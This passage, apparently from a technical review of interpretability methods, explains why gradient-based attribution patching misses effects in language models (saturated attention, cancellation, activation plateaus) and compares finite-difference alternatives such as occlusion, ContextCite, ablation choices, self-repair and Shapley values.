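The log-odds of the weight, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, equal $s-\log C$, so they rise one for one with the score. A small weight $a$ reaches one half once the score has risen by $\log\frac{1-a}{a}$, or about $\log(1/a)$. This rise is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001 and 13.8 for a weight of one in a million. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the same threshold to describe when a head starts to attend to a position it had ignored.

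| Rise in score from $a=0.001$ | New weight | First-order estimate of the change | Actual change | Actual ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0030 | 0.0187 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 0.523 | 0.0070 | 0.522 | 75 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.0100 | 0.956 | 96 |

For a rise of 10, adding the second-order term only increases the estimate from 0.01 to 0.06, which is still too small. Reversing the swap also gives an underestimate. At a weight of 0.957 the slope is 0.042, so the estimate for a fall of 10 is −0.415, less than half of the true change. Both directions give underestimates because both ends of the curve are flat, whereas for the log-probability in the two-token example, one direction gave an underestimate and the other an overestimate.

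Only queries and keys have this problem. If the weights stay fixed, changing a value vector changes the head's output by exactly $a$ times the change, so a value with a small weight has a small gradient and a small effect. (A key that gains weight also takes it from the other keys, a complication that a modified backward pass called GIM addresses.)

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how much of a network's behaviour depends on changes in attention weights. They copied whole hidden states from one run into another at 18,221 combinations of sentence region and layer, in six models with 124 million to one billion parameters. They then repeated the swaps while holding all later attention weights at their original values. The swaps kept 0.90 of their summed effect, so on these tasks most of the influence of a whole hidden state ran through the values and the feedforward layers. The sum can hide single sites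 where attention matters a great deal, and it doesn't show whether attention weights at the other sites stayed the same or changed without affecting the output.

Some changes to the hidden state cross the threshold even when an ordinary swap doesn't. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained directions in the hidden state to push the output as far as possible towards the other run's answer, then copied only the part of the state along each direction. In one test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, they switched the sentiment of a movie review. Copying the verb's whole state at layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 of the full effect of switching the input, while copying only the part along the learned direction moved it by 0.86. With attention held fixed, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09.

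Their proof shows one way this can happen. The full difference between the two states may leave a head's attention score unchanged even though one part of the difference would change it, because the rest cancels that part's effect. The part along the best single direction can raise an attention weight from 0.001 to one half if the length of the score's gradient times the length of the state difference is at least about 13.8. However, the proof covers only the first block that reads the state. In the example, no head's attention rose by more than 0.02 in that block, and the large rise came later. The proof's formula was also no better than simple predictors at predicting where effects would run through attention.

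### Recomputing the softmax

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues identified saturated attention as one of two causes of false negatives (important components with small estimates) in attribution patching. They ranked every query, key, value and head output in the open model Pythia-12B by both measured and estimated effect. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose replacement changed an attention weight considerably.

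Their remedy computes the flat step exactly and approximates only what comes after it. For a query, they combine the query from the corrupted prompt with the keys from the clean prompt and run the softmax. If $a$ is the vector of clean attention weights and $a'$ the vector after the swap, the new estimate is

$$\hat I_{\text{fix}}=(a'-a)^\top\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial a}$$

In the last row of the table, this replaces an estimated change in weight of 0.01 with the actual change of 0.956. The gradient with respect to the weights does not change, so a second flat region later in the network can still hide the effect.

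Keys take more work than queries because every later position can attend to the same key, so the estimate for a key sums the changes over all those queries. If this is done directly, the number of operations grows with the cube of the prompt length, since each key requires a new set of attention weights for each query. But changing a key changes only that key's score for each query. The log-odds of its attention weight shift by the change in score, and the other weights keep their proportions to one another. Kramár and colleagues use this to reduce the growth to the square of the prompt length, the same as for ordinary attention. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

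### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

The other cause of false negatives is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects, which can happen without any flat function. A component can raise the target score directly through the residual stream while also causing a later layer to lower it. The total effect is the sum of the two, so if they nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can bring the estimated total close to zero.

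Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by about 11 percent, the estimated total is $10-10=0$. The neuron drops to the bottom of the list, although neither part of the estimate is badly wrong. Effects can also cancel in the network itself. If the true total were zero, zero would be the right estimate of what activation patching measures.

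GradDrop, the second correction, breaks up the cancellation by switching off one layer at a time in the backward pass. For layer $\ell$, Kramár and colleagues set the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero, which removes every path through the layer. They repeat this for all $L$ layers and combine the resulting estimates $\hat I_\ell$:

$$\hat c_{\text{GradDrop}}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}|\hat I_\ell|$$

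The absolute values keep positive and negative estimates from cancelling again. The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer removes its estimate.

Suppose the neuron above is in a model with 36 layers, and its whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10, and dropping any other layer gives 0. The GradDrop score is $10/35$, or 0.29, which is still too small by a factor of 3.5 but may be enough to put the neuron on the list of components to check.

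A correction like this could also create new false negatives by shrinking accurate estimates, but Kramár and colleagues show that the risk is limited. Most components depend on few of the later layers, and dropping an irrelevant layer leaves the estimate unchanged. If five of 36 layers matter for a component, its score can't fall below 86 percent of the original estimate. A large overestimate would require heavy cancellation between paths, which they consider unlikely but don't rule out.

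The method needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the passes share intermediate results. This is far more computation than plain attribution patching requires, but far less than patching millions of neurons would.

### Results on Pythia models

AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran one set of experiments on feedforward neurons and another on attention components, counting each prompt position separately. The target score was the negative log-probability of the clean prompt's next token.

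They used three single prompt pairs. One asked which country Barcelona is in, with Beijing and China in the corrupted prompt. Another used a sentence about two people in a bar and required the model to name the person who receives a drink. The third paired two unrelated pieces of text. They also used 120 pairs built from six names, and a separate set of prompts that call for "a" or "an".

For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest measured effects, including the passes that check each candidate. The alternatives were patching components in random order, patching random subsets and inferring individual effects from the results, and patching blocks of components and searching the blocks with large effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than all three, and AtP\* needed fewer still on the single prompt pairs. Both were only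 somewhat less effective on the unrelated pair, so the result doesn't depend on a carefully matched corrupted prompt.

Most of the improvement for attention components on the Barcelona prompt came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped with a few neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked very low. For the three most significant of these, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. A ratio of 12.2 means indirect effects cancelled over 90 percent of the direct one. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect to cancel, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

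Averaging over many prompts reduces the benefit of GradDrop, because effects that cancel on one prompt pair often don't cancel on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP\* for single prompt pairs. For sets of prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and no correction for neurons.

AtP\* can still miss components. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components below the top of its ranking and use a statistical test to bound the largest effect among them. In one demonstration that set aside the top 1,024 components, this check found the largest remaining false negative fairly early.

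Kramár and colleagues evaluated only the order of the estimates. They didn't measure how close the estimates were to the true effects, which they list as a limitation. They also chose prompts on which even the smallest model predicted the target well. The confidence factor $1-p_y$ doesn't affect the order, so it could have made the estimates far too small without changing the results. All the models came from one family.

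### Inactive units and normalisation

An inactive ReLU blocks the gradient completely, as in the earlier examples. GPT-2's feedforward units instead use GELU, a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. GELU can pass a small gradient where ReLU passes none, but that gradient can have the opposite sign from the effect of a finite input change.

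GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises, reaching its minimum at an input near −0.75. At an input of −3 its slope is −0.012, so the first-order estimate predicts that raising the input to 1 will lower the output by 0.048. The output actually rises by 0.845. Adding the second-order term moves the estimate further in the wrong direction, to −0.30. *When Attribution Patching Lies* writes the error of attribution patching as a quadratic term plus a cubic remainder, using the fact that GELU, softmax and normalisation are smooth. Smoothness guarantees that such a remainder exists and is bounded, but not that it is small for a step of four units.

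Kramár and colleagues avoid part of the problem by attributing to a neuron's output, after the activation function. Patching the neuron before or after the function has the same measured effect, but the gradient with respect to the output doesn't pass through that neuron's activation function, which may be flat. Scores for earlier parts of the network that act through the neuron are still affected.

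Normalisation layers rescale each hidden state to a standard size, apart from learned adjustments. Doubling the state therefore doesn't change the layer's output, and the slope along the state's own direction is zero. The state just before the final normalisation determines the whole prediction, yet its gradient times input, summed over its coordinates, is exactly zero for every logit, if we ignore a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This state is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added to it. If we score each of these pieces by its dot product with the gradient, the scores add up to zero.

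A two-coordinate example shows the effect on a swap. Suppose the state is $(1,0)$ and the output is the first coordinate after dividing the state by its length. Both partial derivatives are zero, but replacing the state with $(0,1)$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. The second-order term accounts for only half of that drop. Holding the divisor at 1 in the backward pass gives the correct estimate, −1. But for a swap from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$, holding the divisor fixed gives an estimate of +1, although the output doesn't change. The ordinary gradient correctly gives 0 for this swap.

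Whether fixing the divisor helps depends on which of these cases is typical. Nanda recommended holding it fixed, pointing out that the two states in a swap usually have similar lengths but may have quite different directions, especially when the swap replaces a whole residual-stream state. Kramár and colleagues thought fixing the divisor would probably improve estimates for the residual stream but left a proper test to future work.

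### Plateaus in the residual stream

Even when a single weight or unit saturates, the whole network may still respond to a swap, because the change can reach the output through other routes. Several groups have measured the overall response directly by moving a hidden state in small steps and recording the output.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated hidden states near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length constant. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is how much one probability distribution differs from another. For states from real text, the divergence barely changed until the angle reached 40 degrees. States drawn at random showed no such plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel allow for the trivial explanation that GPT-2 behaves oddly on states it never normally produces. Random directions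 are also a weak test for attribution, since most directions in a 768-dimensional space may have little to do with the prediction.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran two prompts and took the states $A$ and $B$ after the first layer at the last position. They then fed the model $A+\alpha(B-A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and recorded $d(\alpha)$, the distance of the final hidden state from its value in the original run. Activation patching goes from $A$ to $B$ in a single step.

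If the network were linear, $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ would be a straight line with a slope of 1. An initial slope below 1 means the gradient misses part of the change. If the initial slope were 0.1, for instance, the first-order estimate of the change in the final state would be only a tenth as long as the actual change.

For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve in Qwen2-0.5B was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between them. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. A logit difference avoids the flat ends of the final softmax, so the flatness must arise earlier in the network. Since both prompts lie on flat parts of the curve, a gradient estimate is too small whichever prompt the swap starts from.

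But the curve was close to a straight line when the last words were "mist" and "dust" in a sentence about a dusty book. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that similar prompts share a region and different prompts occupy separate ones. In the larger Qwen2 models, similar and different pairs behaved more alike, possibly because a more capable model makes finer distinctions between similar prompts.

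A broader test of the pattern used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, sampled from English books, on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve became steeper in the middle as models grew larger and as training went on. Randomly initialised models gave nearly straight lines, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the plateaus. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma didn't. Starting the interpolation after the seventh layer instead of the first smoothed the jump but didn't remove it.

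To find where the plateaus come from, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large and recorded the state after every layer. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary sharper, and early layers had a larger effect than late ones. They then froze parts of the network at their average output over the interpolation. Freezing the feedforward outputs eliminated the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. A variant of the model without layer normalisation gave almost identical curves, although its developers had made it by fine-tuning a model that had normalisation.

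This doesn't contradict what Kramár and colleagues found about saturated attention. A query or key can affect the output only through the attention softmax, so when the softmax is flat, the gradient misses the entire effect. A residual-stream state also acts through its values and the feedforward layers, and the frozen-attention result from Tanyel and Ayvaz suggests that those routes usually carry most of the effect. Recomputing the attention softmax should therefore help with queries and keys but do little for plateaus in the residual stream. Shinkle and Heimersheim also measured the slopes of the feedforward layers along the path and found that they peak clearly at the boundary. However, their detailed results cover only a few prompt pairs in one older model.

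Larger and newer models show a related pattern. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with seven or eight billion parameters. They moved hidden states along circles that keep their length constant and measured how fast the state a few layers later changed. It changed slowly near states from real text and fastest at about 90 degrees from them. An attribution method takes its gradient at one of these real-text states, where the layers are less sensitive than they are farther along the circle.

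Two real states usually had a barrier between them, a stretch where the response sped up. Artificial states with the same overall statistics also lay in slow regions, but pairs of them tended to share a region, with no barrier between them. Barrier height separated real pairs from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair, so 0.5 would mean no separation.

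Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that artificial states had no plateaus. They built these states from the components of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a small number of directions. Their result may differ from the newer one because the two groups constructed their states differently or measured different things. In either case, a gradient at an artificial state may not be representative of gradients at real ones.

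The barriers also correspond to changes in the model's output. Finlayson and colleagues moved states from English text in Llama towards the average state for Chinese text. The model produced English tokens from states on the near side of the barrier and Chinese tokens from states beyond it. They then chose a separate step size for each state, to land at the slowest point of the region on the other side. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the model's top choice was a non-Chinese token 6.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for the best fixed step size. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that the location of the region matters as well as the length of the step.

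Some of these experiments removed nearly all of the preceding context, and the speed measurements cover a few layers rather than the whole network. They show relative sensitivity, so some change may still occur in a slow region. Luick (2024) applied weak perturbations to single tokens in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL and found a scale-invariant regime, where changing the strength of the perturbation doesn't alter the pattern of the response. This is consistent with a slope that is small but informative about small steps, though not about a step that crosses a boundary.

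### Noisy slopes

In a deep ReLU network without residual connections, the gradients at two nearby inputs may also have little in common, because every unit that switches on or off between them changes the slope abruptly. Residual connections reduce this effect, called gradient shattering, because the direct path contributes the same slope at every input.

The slope of $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ swings between −9 and 11 as $x$ changes by a few thousandths, but increasing $x$ by 1 always raises the output by between 0.98 and 1.02. The gradient at a single point therefore gives almost no information about the effect of that step. Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs brings the estimate close to 1. Averaging does not help on a plateau, because the neighbouring slopes are just as small.

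Both problems can occur in the same network at different scales. When Janiak and colleagues moved between two unrelated prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the gates in the last feedforward layer changed sign, but the output seemed to cross only one boundary.

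## Finite-difference attribution: removing, replacing and patching

The direct remedy for a misleading slope is to make the change, run the model again and measure the difference in output. This measurement doesn't use the slope at the current input, so a plateau there can't distort it. But every change requires another forward pass, and the result depends on what replaces the removed part. An important input can also score zero because another input supplies the same information.

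### Removing one piece at a time

Leave-one-out attribution, a form of occlusion, deletes one unit of the input, such as a word or a sentence, and records how far the target score falls. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, write the score of unit $s$ as

$$\xi_s=S(x)-S(x^{(s)})$$

where $x^{(s)}$ is the input without that unit. With $d$ units this takes $d+1$ forward passes, one for the original input and one for each deletion. For a response of several tokens, $S$ can be their average log-probability. If the model returns only text, $S$ can measure how similar the new response is to the original, so the method also works on models that give no access to gradients.

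Deleting a word moves every later word to a new position and may leave a broken sentence. Masking avoids the shift by putting a placeholder where the word was. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) masks tokens in a response to measure how much each contributes to a reward model's score. Replacing each of $N$ tokens in turn takes $N$ forward passes.

For long inputs, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score large units first and split only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. *AttriBoT* (2024) also uses a smaller model to decide which sources to keep. Both methods save many passes, but a sentence whose content appears twice in the input may score low at the first stage and be excluded from later ones.

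### Fitting a simple model to many removals

Another approach removes many pieces at once and infers their individual effects. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split a context into sources, usually sentences, and delete a random half of them on average. They record the probability $f(v)$ of the original response, where $v_j$ is 1 if source $j$ stays and 0 if it goes. After repeating this for several random subsets, they fit a linear surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model:

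$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_jv_j$$

The weight $w_j$ is the attribution of source $j$. The left side is the log-odds of the response, which suits a linear fit because it has no upper or lower limit.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 forward passes for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so they used the lasso, which sets most weights to zero by penalising their absolute size. This works when few sources matter. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of their separate effects. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that linear surrogates have also worked for training examples and for components inside a model.

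Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with other methods on two question-answering datasets and one news-summarisation dataset, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They deleted the one, three or five sources that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the response's log-probability. They also checked how well each method's scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With only 32 passes, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, text similarity and the norm of the log-probability gradient. Both tests measure the effects of deletion, so they favour methods that work by deletion.

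Saturation may also have hurt the gradient method here. The confidence factor $1-p_y$ can't reorder the inputs when the target is a single token, but a response has one factor for each token:

$$\nabla_x\sum_t\log p_t=\sum_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla_x m_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the response's $t$-th token and $m_t$ its log-odds. A date that the model copies from the context with probability 0.999 gets a weight of 0.001, while a filler word with probability 0.6 gets 0.4. The gradient may therefore rank the sources that influenced the filler word above the source of the date.

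Monteiro Paes and colleagues use C-LIME, a variant of LIME that removes only a few units at a time, so the altered inputs stay closer to the original. C-LIME takes five to ten forward passes per unit, or 490 to 980 for 98 sentences, while LIME takes thousands by default.

They tested rankings on eight dataset-model combinations by removing the top-ranked units, up to 20 percent of the tokens, and measuring the area under the resulting curve. Leave-one-out scored within 2.5 points of the best method in all eight, with scores ranging from about 13 to 63. The extra passes therefore improved the ranking only slightly on these tasks.

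### Replacing a token is always a finite step

Swapping one token for another moves the input embedding by at least the distance to the nearest other token's embedding. Because the vocabulary is finite, that distance is greater than zero unless two tokens share the same vector.

The first-order estimate for swapping token $v$ for token $w$ is the new embedding minus the old one, times the gradient:

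$$f(e_w)-f(e_v)\approx(e_w-e_v)^\top\nabla_{e_v}f$$

This estimate goes back to *HotFlip* (2017), which used it to find single-character changes that raise a text classifier's loss. HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that character and a 0 for every other. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the character's embedding. The gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector has one entry for each possible character, and the estimate for a swap is the new character's entry minus the old one's.

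One backward pass and a matrix multiplication thus estimate the effect of every possible single-token swap. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million such swaps, and measuring them all would take one forward pass each.

Prompt search uses the gradient estimate as a filter. *AutoPrompt* (2020) looks for trigger words that make a language model perform a classification task. At each step, it selects the $k$ tokens with the largest estimated gain in log-likelihood, measures each one with a forward pass and keeps the best. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a model, notes that such filters assume the gradient entry for a token predicts the effect of inserting it. As with attribution patching, the later forward passes can't recover a good token that the estimate ranked too low.

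Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *GlitchMiner* on how distance affects the estimate. They searched ten language models for glitch tokens, which a model fails to repeat when asked, using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next-token prediction is, as the target score. At each step, they estimated the entropy of the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, measured it for the eight most promising and moved to the best. Larger neighbourhoods generally led to fewer glitch tokens among the first 1,000 candidates, and searching the whole vocabulary did much worse.

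Wu and colleagues attribute this to the estimate losing accuracy over longer distances, but they counted detected tokens rather than comparing estimated and measured changes. They also note that glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space, so staying nearby could help even if the estimate were equally accurate everywhere. Nearby tokens aren't always useful for attribution, because the natural replacement for "Mary" may be "John" however far apart their embeddings are.

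### How large a step

Embeddings can also change by amounts that don't correspond to any token, so the experimenter has to choose a step size. A small enough step misses the same effects as the gradient. In the two-token example with a margin of 10, lowering the margin by 0.1 changes the log-probability by only −0.000005. Rounding can hide small changes altogether. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common for running language models, values near 10 are 0.0625 apart, so a logit lowered from 10 to 9.98 rounds back to 10.

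*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) bases its step size on how much noise it takes to change the model's prediction. It adds a random vector, scaled by a factor $k$, to one token's embedding and uses binary search to find the largest $k$ that leaves the top prediction unchanged. It repeats this for each token and keeps the smallest $k$. It then adds noise scaled by that $k$ to each token's embedding in turn and records how much the probability of the original prediction drops.

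With ten search steps and ten noise vectors, this takes 20 forward passes per token if the search runs once, and 110 if it runs separately for each vector. The noise must also be large enough to leave any plateau. It has a mean of zero, so its first-order effects cancel on average. For small noise, the expected score then depends on the curvature, which is also close to zero on a plateau.

Too much noise also lowered the faithfulness scores. Averaged over six models, the score was 1.72 with noise vectors of length about 1 and 1.09 with unscaled noise, whose length is roughly 30 to 64 in these models. The scores are logarithms of the ratio to a random attribution, so 0 means no better than random.

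Ghasemi Madani and colleagues found that Noiser beat nine other methods on average in all three of their tasks:

| Method | Factual prompts | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.67 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.04 |

Occlusion clearly beat gradient times input on biographies but not on factual prompts, so finite changes don't always give more faithful attributions by this measure. The measure masks random parts of each embedding in proportion to the token's score, which resembles adding noise and may favour Noiser. The third task tests agreement between distant words, but eight of the nine competing methods have identical published scores for two Gemma models of different sizes. That looks like a copying error, so the averages for this task are unreliable.

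### What to put in place of a component

An attention head or neuron can't be deleted the way a word can, because later layers need some value from it. Ablation replaces its output with a value meant to represent absence. Common choices are zero, the component's average output, and its output on a randomly chosen input (resampling). Activation patching instead uses the component's output on a matched prompt.

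In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the prediction. Deletion removes the information the component carried. Spoofing adds misleading information, so the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they use gradient descent to search for the constant value that gives the smallest loss. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from constant values, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

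The comparison of these choices used GPT-2 small and prompts in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In the matched prompt, the names were replaced with other random names.

| Replacement | Loss with the best constant, as a share of the loss with this replacement | Rank correlation with matched-prompt results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resampled value | 18% | 0.83 |
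| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.91 |
| Matched prompt | 89% | 1 |

The shares are medians over attention heads and feedforward layers. For the median component, zero ablation caused nine times the loss of the best constant. The first column alone doesn't show that the best constant is the right measure, since Li and Janson chose it to make the loss small. The second column is better evidence because the matched prompts weren't chosen that way. Zero ablation results agree least with the matched-prompt results, so zero ablation can change which components look important as well as how large their effects are.

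A fixed replacement can also be a step of very different size from one prompt to the next. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express any replacement value $v$ relative to a pair of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true and a false statement. If a component has the value $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on its partner, then

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}$$

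The original value has $\lambda=1$, the partner's value has $\lambda=-1$, and the midpoint has $\lambda=0$. For a neuron with values of 3 and 1, setting it to zero gives $\lambda=-2$, which is past the partner's value. With values of 3 and 2.9, it gives $\lambda=-59$. Mean ablation is neutral on average over a balanced dataset, but it can also give a $\lambda$ far from zero when a pair's values are close together. A large measured effect may therefore reflect an extreme replacement value rather than an important component.

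### When either of two inputs is enough

A well-chosen replacement doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. The earlier example of a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs up to a cap of 1 can be written as

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$$

At the input $(1,1)$, the gradient and leave-one-out attribution agree that neither input matters, although removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

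The result changes if we start from an empty input. Adding $x_1$ then raises the output from 0 to 1, so $x_1$ is sufficient when its partner is absent, even though it is unnecessary when its partner is present. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) scored tokens for both necessity and sufficiency to study how to shorten a model's written reasoning. They define necessity as the drop in the answer's log-probability when they zero a token's hidden states, and sufficiency as the gain when they copy those states into a run without the reasoning.

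On 100 mathematics solutions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.07. Their top 30 percent overlapped by 28 percent, about as much as two random selections would. Redundancy could produce this pattern, but the two tests also differ in where they change the hidden states.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) hints that ordinary text contains such redundancy. It compares natural prompts with garbled ones, found by an optimiser, that have a similar effect on the model. Replacing a single token with an unknown-word marker generally changed the output distribution less for the natural prompts. The model's output thus seems to depend less on each word of a natural prompt, though this doesn't mean that several words could be removed at once with little effect.

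### Self-repair after ablation

Components inside a model can cover for one another too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how far later components compensate when they ablate an attention head. They compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

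If a head contributes 0.5 directly and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda resampled individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters, using general text rather than a single task. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, so ablation still lowered the logit somewhat. For the same head, the compensation ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's original contribution on others. Rushing and Nanda didn't give one overall percentage because dividing by small direct effects produces extreme values.

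Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation layer. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream shorter, and dividing by a smaller length increases everything that remains. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

when no other component responds. For a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a divisor that shrinks by about 2 percent, so that $S/S'=1.02$, the logit falls by only 0.21. Normalisation has made up for 0.29 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

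Feedforward neurons contribute as well, because some partly cancel a head's direct effect, and ablating the head also removes this cancellation. In Llama-7B, the most strongly compensating neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined.

Removing several heads together can cause larger compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, and the target score stayed 0.97 logits higher than the heads' direct contributions predicted. Changes in other heads and feedforward layers accounted for 0.51 of this. The rest came from normalisation and from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict.

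Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation seen after damage mostly reflects a response already present in the intact model. They varied the value of one or two important neurons in four models with seven to nine billion parameters while the models judged whether statements were true or false. They tested 81 later directions, and the contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly as the neurons moved from their original value to their value for the opposite answer. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the response at intermediate settings well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. The response levelled off when the neurons were pushed beyond the opposite value.

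If a later component responds linearly to an ablation, the gradient already includes that response, so the first-order estimate can match the ablation's measured effect even though both are smaller than the direct effect. The gradient would miss the response of a component that takes over only past some threshold. The evidence for linear responses comes mainly from one task and from directions related to words such as "true" and "false", so it doesn't rule out thresholds elsewhere.

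Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked. This doesn't directly contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, because removing a head often shortens the residual stream, while setting a neuron to its value for the opposite answer doesn't have to.

### Removing subsets and Shapley values

Only changes to several inputs at once can expose redundancy. The Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint payoff that comes from game theory, combines the results of all such changes into one score per input. Starting from nothing, add the inputs one by one in random order, and average how much the output changes when input $i$ arrives. Written as a sum over the sets $S$ that can precede it,

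$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs and $f(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. In the example with the cap, $x_1$ raises the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. So is that of $x_2$. The values always add up to the difference between the full and the empty input, which is the completeness property.

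An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the $d$ units, which takes $2^d$ forward passes. That is over a million for 20 words and about $3\times10^{29}$ for 98 sentences. Sampling random orders takes fewer passes, but each order still needs about $d$, so 100 orders for 98 sentences need nearly 10,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues test L-SHAP, a version that changes only units near the one it scores. The number of passes then grows in proportion to the number of units, but the method can't detect that two distant sentences repeat each other.

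A single averaged score also hides how the inputs work together:

| Output | Slope for $x_1$ at $(1,1)$ | Drop without $x_1$ | Drop without both | Shapley value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value is the same when either input alone is enough, when each contributes half, and when both are necessary. The effects of the individual removals differ across the three cases, so they are worth keeping alongside the Shapley value.

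A linear surrogate fitted to random removals can also detect redundancy, but only when there are few copies. If $k$ inputs each suffice on their own and each is kept with probability one half, ordinary regression gives each a weight of $2^{-(k-1)}$. For two copies this is 0.5, the same as the Shapley value. For ten copies it is 0.002, while the Shapley value is 0.1, because random removal almost never deletes all the other copies. C-LIME would give all ten copies a score of zero if it never removed them all together.

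The search takes much less computation when we know which components to remove first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output, and eight heads that earlier work had identified as their backups. When heads were ranked by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model, a backup ranked above another head only 60 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). When they were ranked by how much their effects grew after the three main heads were removed, this rose to 94 percent.

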